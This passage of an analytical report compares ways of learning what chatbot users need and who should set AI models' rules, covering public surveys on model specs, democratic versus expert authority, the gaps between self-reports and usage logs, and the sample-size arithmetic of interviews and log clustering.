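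Anthropic has not had the public write its rules since then. According to *Living constitutions*, the philosopher Amanda Askell is the primary author of Claude's current constitution, and she drew on the understanding of AI researchers who had worked with Claude.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI kept its own ruleset, the Model Spec, and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could comment in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, scored rubric items OpenAI had prepared and wrote some of their own.

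OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and compared its rankings with theirs. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. The company also warns that the model was trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's rules.

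Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A company may also have commercial, legal or political reasons to be cautious about these subjects.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings this closely.

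The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, reproduces some of the decisions:

| Subject | What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the Spec would allow it regardless of the topic, politician or party, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them |
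| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Many favored allowing more of it | Declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share favored allowing it | Postponed, although OpenAI already agreed in principle, until it had done more work on safeguards |

OpenAI adopted the change that clarified an existing permission in the Spec, but not the proposal to loosen a restriction on political targeting. It argues that participants gave their preferences on specific prompts without necessarily considering wider effects on society, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means that a survey designed this way could hardly have led the company to relax such a rule, however many people wanted it to. To find out whether people would still favor tailored political content,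 OpenAI would have to explain the risk and give them time to discuss it.

The company also did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals. It lists this as a limitation of the study, along with doubts about whether people would see such an automated process as legitimate.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose an edit to the spec, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from different parts of the company approves the final version. OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment and has made many changes in response to public feedback, but the public has no vote on the rules.

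### The case for letting people decide

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine who should have the authority to set a model's rules. They call an approach "epistocratic" if it defers to moral theories or people with expertise in them, and "democratic" if it lets those affected decide. They separate this choice from the technical problem of making a model follow the rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic used the same training method for its own constitution and the public's.

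One argument for democracy is that it produces better rules. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, so defenders of democracy have to show that the public's mistakes would be less serious than the experts'.

Defenders can also appeal to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem concerns a vote between a right and a wrong option. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are rarely independent and that the theorem could apply to a panel of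 experts too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, whereas many people favor a vote because they doubt that anyone can know the answer to a moral question.

Another argument holds even if experts would write better rules. Reasonable people disagree deeply about what is right, so a company can't justify its rules by proving them correct. If it imposes them anyway, it may be coercing its users. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. A fair vote among those affected might justify such a rule politically, even though nobody could prove it morally right.

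Whether the refusal is coercive depends on the user's alternatives. If the user can easily buy the meat in person or switch to another assistant, Steingrüber and Baum see no more coercion than in a supermarket that sells only vegan food. If everyone had to shop through the same assistant, the refusal would be a serious restriction. The argument for democratic control is therefore much stronger for a model people can't avoid, such as one a government uses to handle benefit claims, than for one of several competing chatbots.

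Voting also requires someone to choose the voters, the questions and the voting rule beforehand, and people may reasonably reject those choices. In Collective Constitutional AI, researchers decided to consult only Americans and to accept 95 ideas. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values will agree on too little to regulate a model. The high cutoff in Anthropic's experiment shows how this could happen. If the company then fills the gaps itself, it is again imposing its own values.

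### The case for letting experts decide

Experts know about some dangers that users don't, such as the side effects of a cancer drug. They may also have more time to consider how a rule affects people who aren't in the conversation. Bergman and colleagues had outside reviewers check the community rules against safety practice, law and human rights. The researchers left this feedback out of the final 38 rules to defer to the participants. But the review revealed some conflicts, and the researchers accept that deferring to experts may sometimes be a "necessary corrective".

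Experts may also be able to justify a choice without claiming to know which moral theory is true. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right:

$$EC(a)=\sum_i p_i\,CW_i(a)$$

Here p is the probability of a moral view and CW is how good or bad the action a would be according to that view. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that buying meat is fine and worth 1 point to the user, and a 20% chance that it is seriously wrong and worth −10. The expected value of buying it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. Refusing scores 0, so the assistant should refuse.

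The figures are invented, but they show why this method may not satisfy the user. The expert believes buying meat is probably fine but still arrives at a rule against it. The user could dispute the probabilities, the points or the decision to multiply them, and has no obvious reason to defer to the expert on any of these. The method makes the expert's choices consistent, but consistency alone doesn't entitle anyone to make those choices for other people.

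Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own. They suggest combining expert judgment with input from the people affected, at least for some uses. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter in a case, and experts could add missing ones or veto some. They also suggest preventing any one model or set of values from becoming unavoidable.

This seems the most sensible position, but if experts have a veto, it matters who appoints them. In OpenAI's survey, the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. Its reasons for rejecting tailored political content may well have been good, but the participants had no way to challenge them.

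An independent body could reduce that conflict of interest. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast AI should advance. A similar assembly could decide disputed questions about a chatbot's behavior after hearing from experts. Companies might have to accept its decisions voluntarily, at least in the United States, because a law that dictated the contents of their constitutions would run into the First Amendment, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*

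## Do people's accounts of their use match the logs, and who is missing from each?

Whoever decides how a chatbot should behave, whether a company, a panel of experts or the public, needs to know how people use it. When what people say in interviews doesn't match the usage logs, a developer has to work out why.

### What 1,250 professionals said about their work

Anthropic found such a disagreement when it first tried its AI interviewer, before the 80,508 interviews with Claude users. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 10-to-15-minute interviews with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs such as writing and visual art. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, but all of them had another main job. In the general workforce sample, the largest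 groups worked in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts and media (14%).

Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which people work with AI, from automation, in which AI does tasks for them. A teacher augments her work if she develops a lesson plan with a chatbot over several messages, and automates it if she asks for a finished plan. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic's latest analysis of Claude conversations at the time had found a more even split, with 47% of tasks involving augmentation and 49% automation.

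Anthropic lists several possible explanations without choosing among them. One is that the participants were not the people in the log. They talked about AI in general, including image and music tools, which Claude doesn't provide, and they may use different products for different tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 76.5% of 408 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to research also used another AI service more than once a month. Someone who talks problems through with ChatGPT and has Claude write code could truthfully describe their use as mostly augmentation, even though Claude's log would show only automation.

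Another explanation is that people keep working after the conversation ends. If the teacher asks for a finished plan and then spends an hour rewriting it, she may well call that working with AI, but the log contains only her request and the plan.

People may also give a flattering account of themselves. Among general workforce interviewees, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker told nobody about their process. All 125 creative professionals wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many acknowledged that AI had sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist estimated the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". The creative professionals' answers show that people's general view of their use can differ from the details they give in the same interview, though this can't explain the 65% by itself.

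The two percentages also count different things. The 65% is a share of people, each classified by their main way of using AI, whereas the 47% is a share of tasks. This difference could produce the whole gap even if everyone described their use correctly. Suppose 100 people each give a chatbot ten tasks. For 65 of them, six of the tasks are augmentation, and for the other 35, only two are. All 65 would be right to name augmentation as AI's main role, but augmentation would make up only (65 × 6 + 35 × 2)/1,000, or 46%, of all the tasks.

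Definitions also vary between log studies. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the ChatGPT usage study, reports in his newsletter Forklightning that 52% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025 asked for information or advice instead of having the model produce something. Anthropic had recently found that people increasingly delegated whole tasks to Claude. Deming points out that the two studies gave their labeling models different instructions, and that Anthropic counted only conversations that matched a job task, while the ChatGPT study counted everything.

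To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need interviews and logs from the same people. Anthropic plans to do something close to this with scientists who receive its grants, by comparing their hopes for AI with their Claude conversations.

### How accurate are self-reports?

Research on social media suggests how large the errors can be. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared what TikTok users said about their use with records they had donated. About 60% of users reported a range that included the time they had actually spent, allowing for an error of 25%. Almost all the others overestimated their time. Users were more accurate about how often they used the app, and 74% gave an answer that matched the records.

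People may be more likely to underreport their AI use than overreport it. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The two figures should be similar on average, since every student is also someone else's peer. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and to worry about seeming unable to do the work. But students might also overestimate their peers' use, as KQED notes, and surveys alone can't show which explanation is right.

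Developers therefore can't correct self-reports by a standard amount, because whether people overestimate or underestimate their use may depend on the product and how they feel about using it. Developers still need self-reports, however. The TikTok researchers relied on users' own answers about addiction because the records don't show whether the app harmed anyone.

Logs are better than interviews at revealing habits that people would hardly think to mention. *RealCompanion* (2026) examined ten people's conversations with an AI companion. More than half of the companion's messages came with suggested replies that users could tap, but only 33 of the 12,795 messages users sent matched one. Only 3.4% of users' messages depended on anything said earlier, which is surprising given how much research on companions concerns memory. Ten people are too few to generalize from, and the figure doesn't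 show that memory is unimportant, since someone who rarely mentions the past could still be very upset if a companion forgot that their father had died.

### Is emotional support the leading use or a marginal one?

Sources disagree widely about how often people use AI for emotional support and companionship, from ranking it first to putting it at a fraction of a percent of use. In 2025, Marc Zao-Sanders published a ranking of 100 uses of generative AI in which "therapy/companionship" rose from second to first. New Savanna's *Therapy/Companionship is currently the top use of generative AI* (2025) reproduces part of the report. Zao-Sanders drew mainly on Reddit discussions, relied on expert judgment to select the uses, and scored each from 0 to 10 for reach and impact. Therapy and companionship scored 9 for reach. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, objects that the report didn't include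 a methodology, so it is hard to know what a 9 means.

Forum posts also favor uses that people find interesting to discuss. New Savanna reproduces four user quotations for this entry, and in only one does someone describe their own use: a person with a brain injury talks to a chatbot every day. The others are a suggestion to build an AI friend, a prediction about what lonely people will do, and a mention of a thread about people who analyze their moods with AI. Such posts show that the subject matters to people, but not how many people use AI this way. The use was first again in the 2026 ranking, ahead of troubleshooting and "fun and nonsense", according to Six Pixels' *The Most Human Thing About Artificial Intelligence*.

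Deming says the ranking is "not true at all" of ChatGPT, where the closest category is relationships and personal reflection. For Claude, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to search about 4.5 million conversations for "affective" ones, meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need. Most of these concerned interpersonal advice or coaching. The nearest category in the 80,508 interviews is the wish for "personal transformation", which, according to Flare Collective's *Anthropic Just Surveyed 81,000 People*, covers personal growth, emotional wellbeing and companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collects results from surveys of the general population.

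| What the source counts | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that people discuss on forums | New Savanna | First of 100 |
| ChatGPT messages | Forklightning | 1.9% |
| Claude conversations | Anthropic | 2.9% affective, including under 0.5% companionship or role-play |
| Claude users' main wishes | Anthropic | 13.7% |
| US adults who have used AI this way | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | 16% for companionship, 24% for mental health |

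Most of these figures can be true at once. If p is the share of users who ever seek emotional support, k is the number of such conversations each of them has, and n is the average number of conversations per user, then:

$$\text{share of conversations}=p\times\frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose the average user has 100 conversations a year, and 24% of users each have ten about their mental health. The mental health conversations would make up 0.24 × 10/100, or 2.4%, of the log. A developer who saw only that figure might think very few users discuss their mental health, when almost a quarter do.

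Real histories show a similar pattern. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people. A language model labeled 6,639 of them as being about mental health, which is 3.5% of the total but nearly nine conversations per person on average. The share was 5.7% among people with at least moderate depression symptoms and 3.1% among the rest. The participants were a convenience sample from three countries and nobody had validated the labels, so the exact figures may not hold for ChatGPT users in general. Still, an average over all conversations can hide a group that depends on the model more than others do.

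A small share of a very large log is still a lot of messages. ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the title of United Nations University's article on the study, so 1.9% would be about 48 million a day.

Surveys can also overstate use, because asking whether someone has ever done something counts people who tried it only once. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion. Of those users, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% (about 1.5% of the whole sample) used one daily.

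The share of conversations counted as affective also depends on the definition. Anthropic first excluded requests for stories and other content. A man who asked Claude for a story about a divorce very like his own would not be counted, even if the story comforted him. Anthropic also excluded role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that in about 6% people sought personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice*. More than half of those conversations were about health or careers, so the 6% covers different needs from the affective share.

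*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured companionship in three ways among 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In a survey, only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with a chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 who donated chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship.

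The last figure needs some caution because one conversation was enough to count, and some of the romance was probably storytelling. Zhang and colleagues also report a figure of 47.8% for people who hadn't named companionship as their main use, which is too low to be consistent with 92.9% overall unless nearly all the donors had named it. The gap between the first two figures doesn't have this problem, and it shows how much a forced choice can conceal. A developer might reasonably use people's main reason for using a product to decide what to build first, but would do better to know how many people become attached at all when deciding whether a model needs criteria for handling emotional attachment.

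### Whose conversations are in the log?

A log's contents also depend on who chose the product. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on Claude conversations and on two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding was common in all three, but the other leading uses differed. Many WildChat users, who had free access to AI models, wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS contained more attempts to test what a model could or would do, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. On Claude, writing, research and education each made up 6% to 10% of conversations. A developer who had only the LMSYS data might spend a lot of effort on criteria for users who were trying to provoke the model.

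Even coding makes up different shares of use in different products. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reports that programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related Claude conversations. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including those unrelated to work. By Deming's count, technical help, which includes programming, made up 10% of ChatGPT's work messages, still less than a third of Claude's share. A reader of Deming's newsletter suggests that programmers prefer other tools, such as Claude, for code. If so, coding may be less common in ChatGPT's logs partly because people who need help with it use other products.

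Like the ChatGPT study, Clio's published results leave out business accounts. They also leave out everyone who uses Claude through another company's software. A lawyer whose firm pays for Claude would be missing, and so would a bank customer who talks to Claude through the bank's app. These people may have very different needs from someone with a personal account. The lawyer, for example, may need answers that a colleague can check line by line.

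Teenagers are missing too, because the ChatGPT study covered only adults and Claude.ai doesn't admit anyone under 18. A company that offers them a model therefore can't rely on either study to learn what teenagers need. Yet *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites one survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship, and another in which 13% used it for emotional support.

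### Non-users and people who don't take part

Interviews miss people for other reasons. The 80,508 participants all had Claude accounts and chose to respond. Crowdwork platforms can reach people who use other products or none, but an invitation that mentions AI is likely to attract people who are interested in it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey on Prolific titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". The researchers suspect the title drew people who knew more about AI, and add that Prolific's participants already tend to know more about technology than the public does. Anthropic warns that the 1,250 professionals it interviewed may also have had more experience with AI, or a more positive view of it, than other workers.

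Asking people to hand over their chat histories gives them another chance to drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions* found that people who donated their histories used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't. This suggests that the request didn't skew the sample towards heavier or lighter users, but both groups had already joined a study and were established ChatGPT users.

Around the time of the Claude interviews, Anthropic also surveyed the general public. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the answers of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in November and December 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. Only about 6% used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives.

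Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer came first, at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36%. Therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest. Claude users, by contrast, most often wished for professional excellence, followed by personal transformation.

This contrast arises partly because Anthropic asked the public about its hopes for AI as a technology, but asked Claude users what AI could do for them personally. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely could still put a cure for cancer first. The ranking therefore shows that few people consider emotional support one of the best things AI could offer, not that few people need it. The ranking is also less useful than the interviews for writing criteria, because a developer can't learn from "cure diseases" how a model should answer anyone.

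In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Similarly, 46% of daily users at work worried about becoming unable to think without AI, compared with 62% of people who never used it at work. Using AI may reassure people, or less worried people may be more willing to use it. In either case, a developer who interviews only users will underestimate how common these worries are.

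In most of the 14 kinds of work in the survey, a majority of people wanted no AI in their own jobs. These people rarely appear in usage logs, but other people's use of AI can still affect them. In the pilot, a salesperson reported that colleagues could tell when AI had written an email and felt slighted. A colleague's wish for a personal reply doesn't appear in the conversation where the sender asks for the email, so clustering would not find it. A developer who knew about this wish could add a criterion that the model ask the sender for a personal detail to include.

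Even this survey used an online panel, so it missed people who are not online. They may have needs that a model could meet by telephone or through a relative, but a developer would have to discover those needs some other way.

### How a badly served need disappears

People who get a poor result from a model may not try that task again. Suppose 1,000 people want help with emails, which the model handles well, and another 1,000 want help checking a rental agreement, which it handles poorly. Each month, 80% of the remaining email users and 20% of the remaining rental-agreement users come back (again, the figures are invented). After three months, 512 people are still asking about emails and only eight about rental agreements. The two needs began equally common, but email users now outnumber the others 64 to 1 in the log, and Clio's minimum group size could remove the eight people altogether.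 A developer who ranked needs by their counts would then work on emails first.

In Anthropic's pilot interviews with 125 scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI with their research, and many hoped for a model that could propose hypotheses and design experiments. They mostly used AI to review literature, write code and draft papers. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews. A developer who saw only a log of these scientists' conversations could easily have concluded that they needed help only with writing and code. The interviews date from 2025, so scientists may now hand over more of their research to AI.

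A provider's rules can also keep a use out of its logs. Less than 0.1% of Claude conversations involved romantic or sexual role-play, which Anthropic attributes partly to training Claude to discourage it. In the Character.AI histories, 68.0% of sessions included romance or intimacy. Anthropic therefore can't use the 0.1% as evidence that few people want such role-play.

A company could look for people who stop using its model after a bad answer, but only by following the same users over time. Anthropic's study of affective conversations included no user-level analysis, so it could show whether people sounded happier at the end of a conversation but not whether they came back. Interviewers can ask directly about abandoned uses if they also recruit people who have stopped using the model.

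The same gap affects methods that learn rules from behavior. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) trains models to follow an online community's norms without asking its members for their preferences. The method represents replies as embeddings and ranks a new reply higher if it lies close to many that the community has accepted in similar discussions. On several Reddit communities, it picked the reply that members had voted for in 58% to 72% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. That makes it a usable signal for groups that can't afford to pay people to compare answers.

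But people can accept something without approving of it, and Gerard and Volkova warn that the method learns the preferences of "those who remain". It leaves out people who read without posting and people who have left, though the resulting model may affect them too. Some of the test communities were forums about eating disorders. If the regulars on such a forum welcomed tips on eating less, members harmed by the tips might leave, and the method would learn that the community approves of such tips. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting the people affected before using the method on a mental health forum.

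## How many needs does each method find, and at what cost?

Interviews can reveal needs that never appear in usage logs, but only if the researcher talks to someone who has the need and mentions it. This is more likely when the need is common and the researcher interviews more people.

### The chance of missing a need

Let p be the share of people who would voice a particular need if someone interviewed them. One interview misses the need with probability 1 − p, so n interviews all miss it with probability:

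$$P(\text{missed})=(1-p)^n$$

If one person in ten would voice a need, 20 interviews have a 12% chance of missing it and 30 interviews have a 4% chance. If only one person in a hundred would voice it, 30 interviews have a 74% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of hearing a need, a researcher must conduct about 3/p interviews, where p is the share of people who would voice it. That means about 30 interviews for the first need and 300 for the second.

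The share of people who have a need is usually larger than p, because some of them don't mention it. If half of all users want a chatbot to remember their diet, but only one in five of those users would think to say so, p is 0.1. If follow-up questions prompt twice as many of them to mention the need, an interviewer needs only about half as many interviews to have the same chance of finding it.

### Estimating what 30 interviews missed

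This formula covers one need at a time. To estimate how much of the whole list they had found, Griffin and Hauser also had to account for some needs being much more likely to come up than others. In their interviews about coolers and picnic baskets, one need was mentioned by 24 of the 30 people, and 43 others by only two people each.

They assumed that p varies across needs according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Averaging over the curve gives the share of all needs that n interviews should find:

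$$E_n=1-\frac{\Gamma(n+\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(n+\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction is the share of needs still missing, and it is easier to calculate one interview at a time. From their counts, Griffin and Hauser estimated α at 1.45 and β at 7.64. After one interview, the missing share is 7.64/9.09, or 84%. The second interview multiplies this by 8.64/10.09, which leaves 72%, and the third by 9.64/11.09. These fractions get closer to 1 because the needs that are easy to hear about are found first.

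| Interviews | Share of needs found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 100 | 98% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the data, and the model slightly overestimated how many needs two to twelve interviews would find. If the 220 needs found were 90% of the total, there were about 245, and the interviews missed about 25. These estimates depend heavily on the variation in p. If every need had the average 16% chance of coming up in each interview, 30 interviews would have found 99.5% of them.

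A later study of office equipment, with nine interviews and eight focus groups, found an estimated 98% of the needs. By then interviewers kept track of what earlier customers had told them and probed for anything new, which may explain the improvement, although the product was also different. Two one-hour interviews found 51% of the needs that the whole study found, and one two-hour focus group found 50%. The two formats therefore found about the same number of needs per hour, although some market researchers expect groups to do better because people build on each other's ideas. A focus group also requires paying six to eight people to attend.

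### A second reader can be worth more than ten more interviews

Analysts also miss some of the needs in the transcripts. Griffin and Hauser gave the cooler interviews to seven analysts: an expert in qualitative research, two students and four teams of engineers. Everyone except the expert had about half an hour of training. On average, each analyst found 54% of the needs, with a range of 45% to 68%. The expert was near the bottom of that range and the engineers were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have fixed ideas about what counts as a need, though one expert is too few to establish that.

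They fitted the same kind of model to the analysts, which implies that two analysts would find about 78% of the needs in the transcripts, and four about 95%. Multiplying the share of needs that come up in the interviews by the share that analysts spot gives a rough estimate for the whole process. One analyst reading 30 interviews would find about 0.90 × 0.54, or 48%, of all the needs. Two analysts reading 20 interviews would find about 0.84 × 0.78, or 65%. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation assumes that a need many people mention is no easier for an analyst to spot, which is unlikely. Still, a team with one analyst should probably hire another before scheduling more interviews.

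However, reading transcripts is expensive. One large American company told Griffin and Hauser that it spent $10,000 to $20,000 directly on 30 interviews, plus more than 250 hours of staff time to watch the interviews, read the transcripts and summarize the needs. At $100 an hour, the staff time cost more than the interviews. These prices are from around 1991.

### When interviews stop producing anything new

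Most researchers stop at saturation rather than fitting a model, and several reviews have collected evidence on how soon that happens. According to *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), studies with real data typically reached it after 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups. Most of these studies had narrow aims and participants who were similar to one another. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) recommends 9 interviews for finding themes but 24 for understanding what those themes mean to people. It suggests 20 to 40 interviews at each site for themes that recur across places or cultures.

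These numbers are lower than Griffin and Hauser's partly because a theme is broader than a need.

Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) used more detailed codes in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*. They went back to five studies in which patients or doctors discussed medicines in online interviews, and recorded when each code first appeared. The studies had between 30 and 70 interviews and 200 to 657 codes. In all five, 90% of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, but new ones kept appearing until the last interview or close to it, regardless of the study's size.

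So 100% here means only all the codes that a study found before it ended. If the researchers had continued, they would probably have found more, and the 90% point would have come later. The interviews were also fairly structured, and in three of the studies the researchers had written almost all the codes beforehand. A developer who wants to discover unknown needs would have to ask more open questions, and Squire and colleagues expect that to require more interviews.

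One study combined patients with diabetes and patients with an unrelated gynecological condition. Of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point, the researchers had to add 69% during the analysis, compared with 18% to 27% in the other studies. Users of a general chatbot differ from each other far more than these patients did, so a developer should probably interview separate groups, such as students and carers, and check for saturation in each.

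*Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a common stopping rule, which is to analyze perhaps ten interviews and then continue until about three in a row add nothing new. This rule is easy to satisfy by luck. If five needs are still missing and each has a 5% chance of coming up in any interview, there is a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that none of them comes up in the next three interviews, and the researcher would then stop without having found any of the five.

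### The same arithmetic for a log

A developer with a usage log can look at far more people, but clustering needs more than one example of a use. Suppose a need appears in one of every 100,000 conversations and the system drops groups with fewer than 50 conversations, an example threshold from Annamalai and colleagues. The developer would need about five million conversations to expect 50 examples. Processing them would cost about $2,400 at Clio's published 2024 rate.

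Even then, the sample would contain at least 50 examples only about half the time, because the number varies by chance. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 6.2 million conversations, which would cost roughly $3,000.

The minimum cluster size greatly affects the cost. Willison quotes a speaker in an Anthropic video who says the goal is for no cluster to represent fewer than 1,000 users. With that minimum, if each conversation came from a different user, finding a need this rare would require 100 million conversations and cost about $49,000.

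A need may not get its own group even if the log contains enough examples of it. If an analyst divides five million conversations into 10,000 groups, the average group has 500, and 50 conversations about a rare need could easily end up in a larger group. Reducing the average to 50 would take 100,000 groups, and someone would then have to search through 100,000 titles.

A developer who already suspects that a need exists can search for it directly. Tamkin and colleagues describe a screener for Clio, a small model that answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation and keeps only those with a yes. For a rare need, the screener must be extremely accurate. If about ten in a million conversations contained the need, a screener that wrongly answered yes once in 1,000 conversations would add about 1,000 false examples.

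The computing price excludes staff time and the cost of building the system and attracting enough users to produce five million conversations. A small company might take years to collect a log that size.

### Interviews and reviews of toothbrushes

These calculations don't show whether a written record contains the same needs as interviews. In *Identifying Customer Needs from User-Generated Content*, Timoshenko and Hauser (2018) tested this for oral care products. They started with 86 needs that professional analysts had found through interviews. Analysts then read 8,000 randomly chosen sentences from Amazon reviews and matched them to those needs, noting any needs that weren't on the list.

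| Source | Needs from the interviews | New needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 86 | 0 | 86 of 94 |
| 8,000 review sentences | 74 | 8 | 82 of 94 |
| 12,000 review sentences | 83 | 8 | 91 of 94 |

The first 8,000 review sentences missed 12 of the needs found in the interviews, but another 4,000 sentences contained nine of those. Together, the 12,000 sentences covered 97% of the combined list of needs, compared with 91% for the interviews.

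The interviews served as the benchmark because no complete list of oral-care needs exists, and market researchers have relied on interviews for decades. Working from the interview list may have made its needs easier to find in the reviews, because analysts who already know that people want to be "able to tell if I have bad breath" will recognize a sentence about it more easily than analysts who have to formulate the need themselves. It may also have made new needs harder to notice, since analysts with a list tend to fit sentences to it.

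The combined list may also be incomplete. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If we treat the interviews and the first 8,000 review sentences as two catches, the estimated total is 86 × 82/74, or about 95 needs, only one more than the researchers found. This method assumes that needs found in the interviews are no more likely than others to appear in the reviews. Needs that are easy to put into words probably appear in both, so 95 is likely to be too low. A need that people are too embarrassed to mention in an interview or a public review could be missing from both.

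The labels were also imperfect. Two coders agreed about 70% of the time, and one coder who did the labeling twice gave the same answer about 80% of the time. An analyst could therefore have missed some needs that seemed absent from the reviews.

Many review sentences contain no need or repeat one that the analyst has already seen. Timoshenko and Hauser therefore trained a neural network to discard uninformative sentences, grouped the rest by meaning and had analysts read sentences from different groups. The analysts still interpreted the sentences themselves. In a later study of wood stain, this method reduced the number of sentences to read from 14,341 to 1,000.

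Timoshenko and Hauser also tested the shortcut of ignoring needs that reviewers mentioned less often than the median. A company that did this would miss 29% of the needs that customers rated as highly important and 72% of the "hidden opportunities", needs that existing products serve poorly. This agrees with Griffin and Hauser's finding that people don't mention important needs more often than other needs.

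### Why a chat log isn't a collection of reviews

An AI developer with a large log may still need interviews, because logs can lack the explanations of likes and dislikes that people write in product reviews. The toothbrush buyer who missed the 30-second timer described the problem and how it affected the decision to buy. Someone who uses a chatbot to rewrite an email types the email and, if the answer is poor, may just close the window without explaining why.

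For an AI model, the closest equivalent of a product review would be an app store review, a forum post or a comment left after rating an answer. A developer could also select messages in which users complain. These sources would probably be much better for finding needs than a random sample of conversations, though they leave out users who don't bother to complain.

Another advantage of reviews is that anyone can read them. Timoshenko and Hauser's analysts could reread and reconsider a sentence, whereas an analyst using Clio sees only titles, descriptions and counts.

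### Can a model do the analyst's work?

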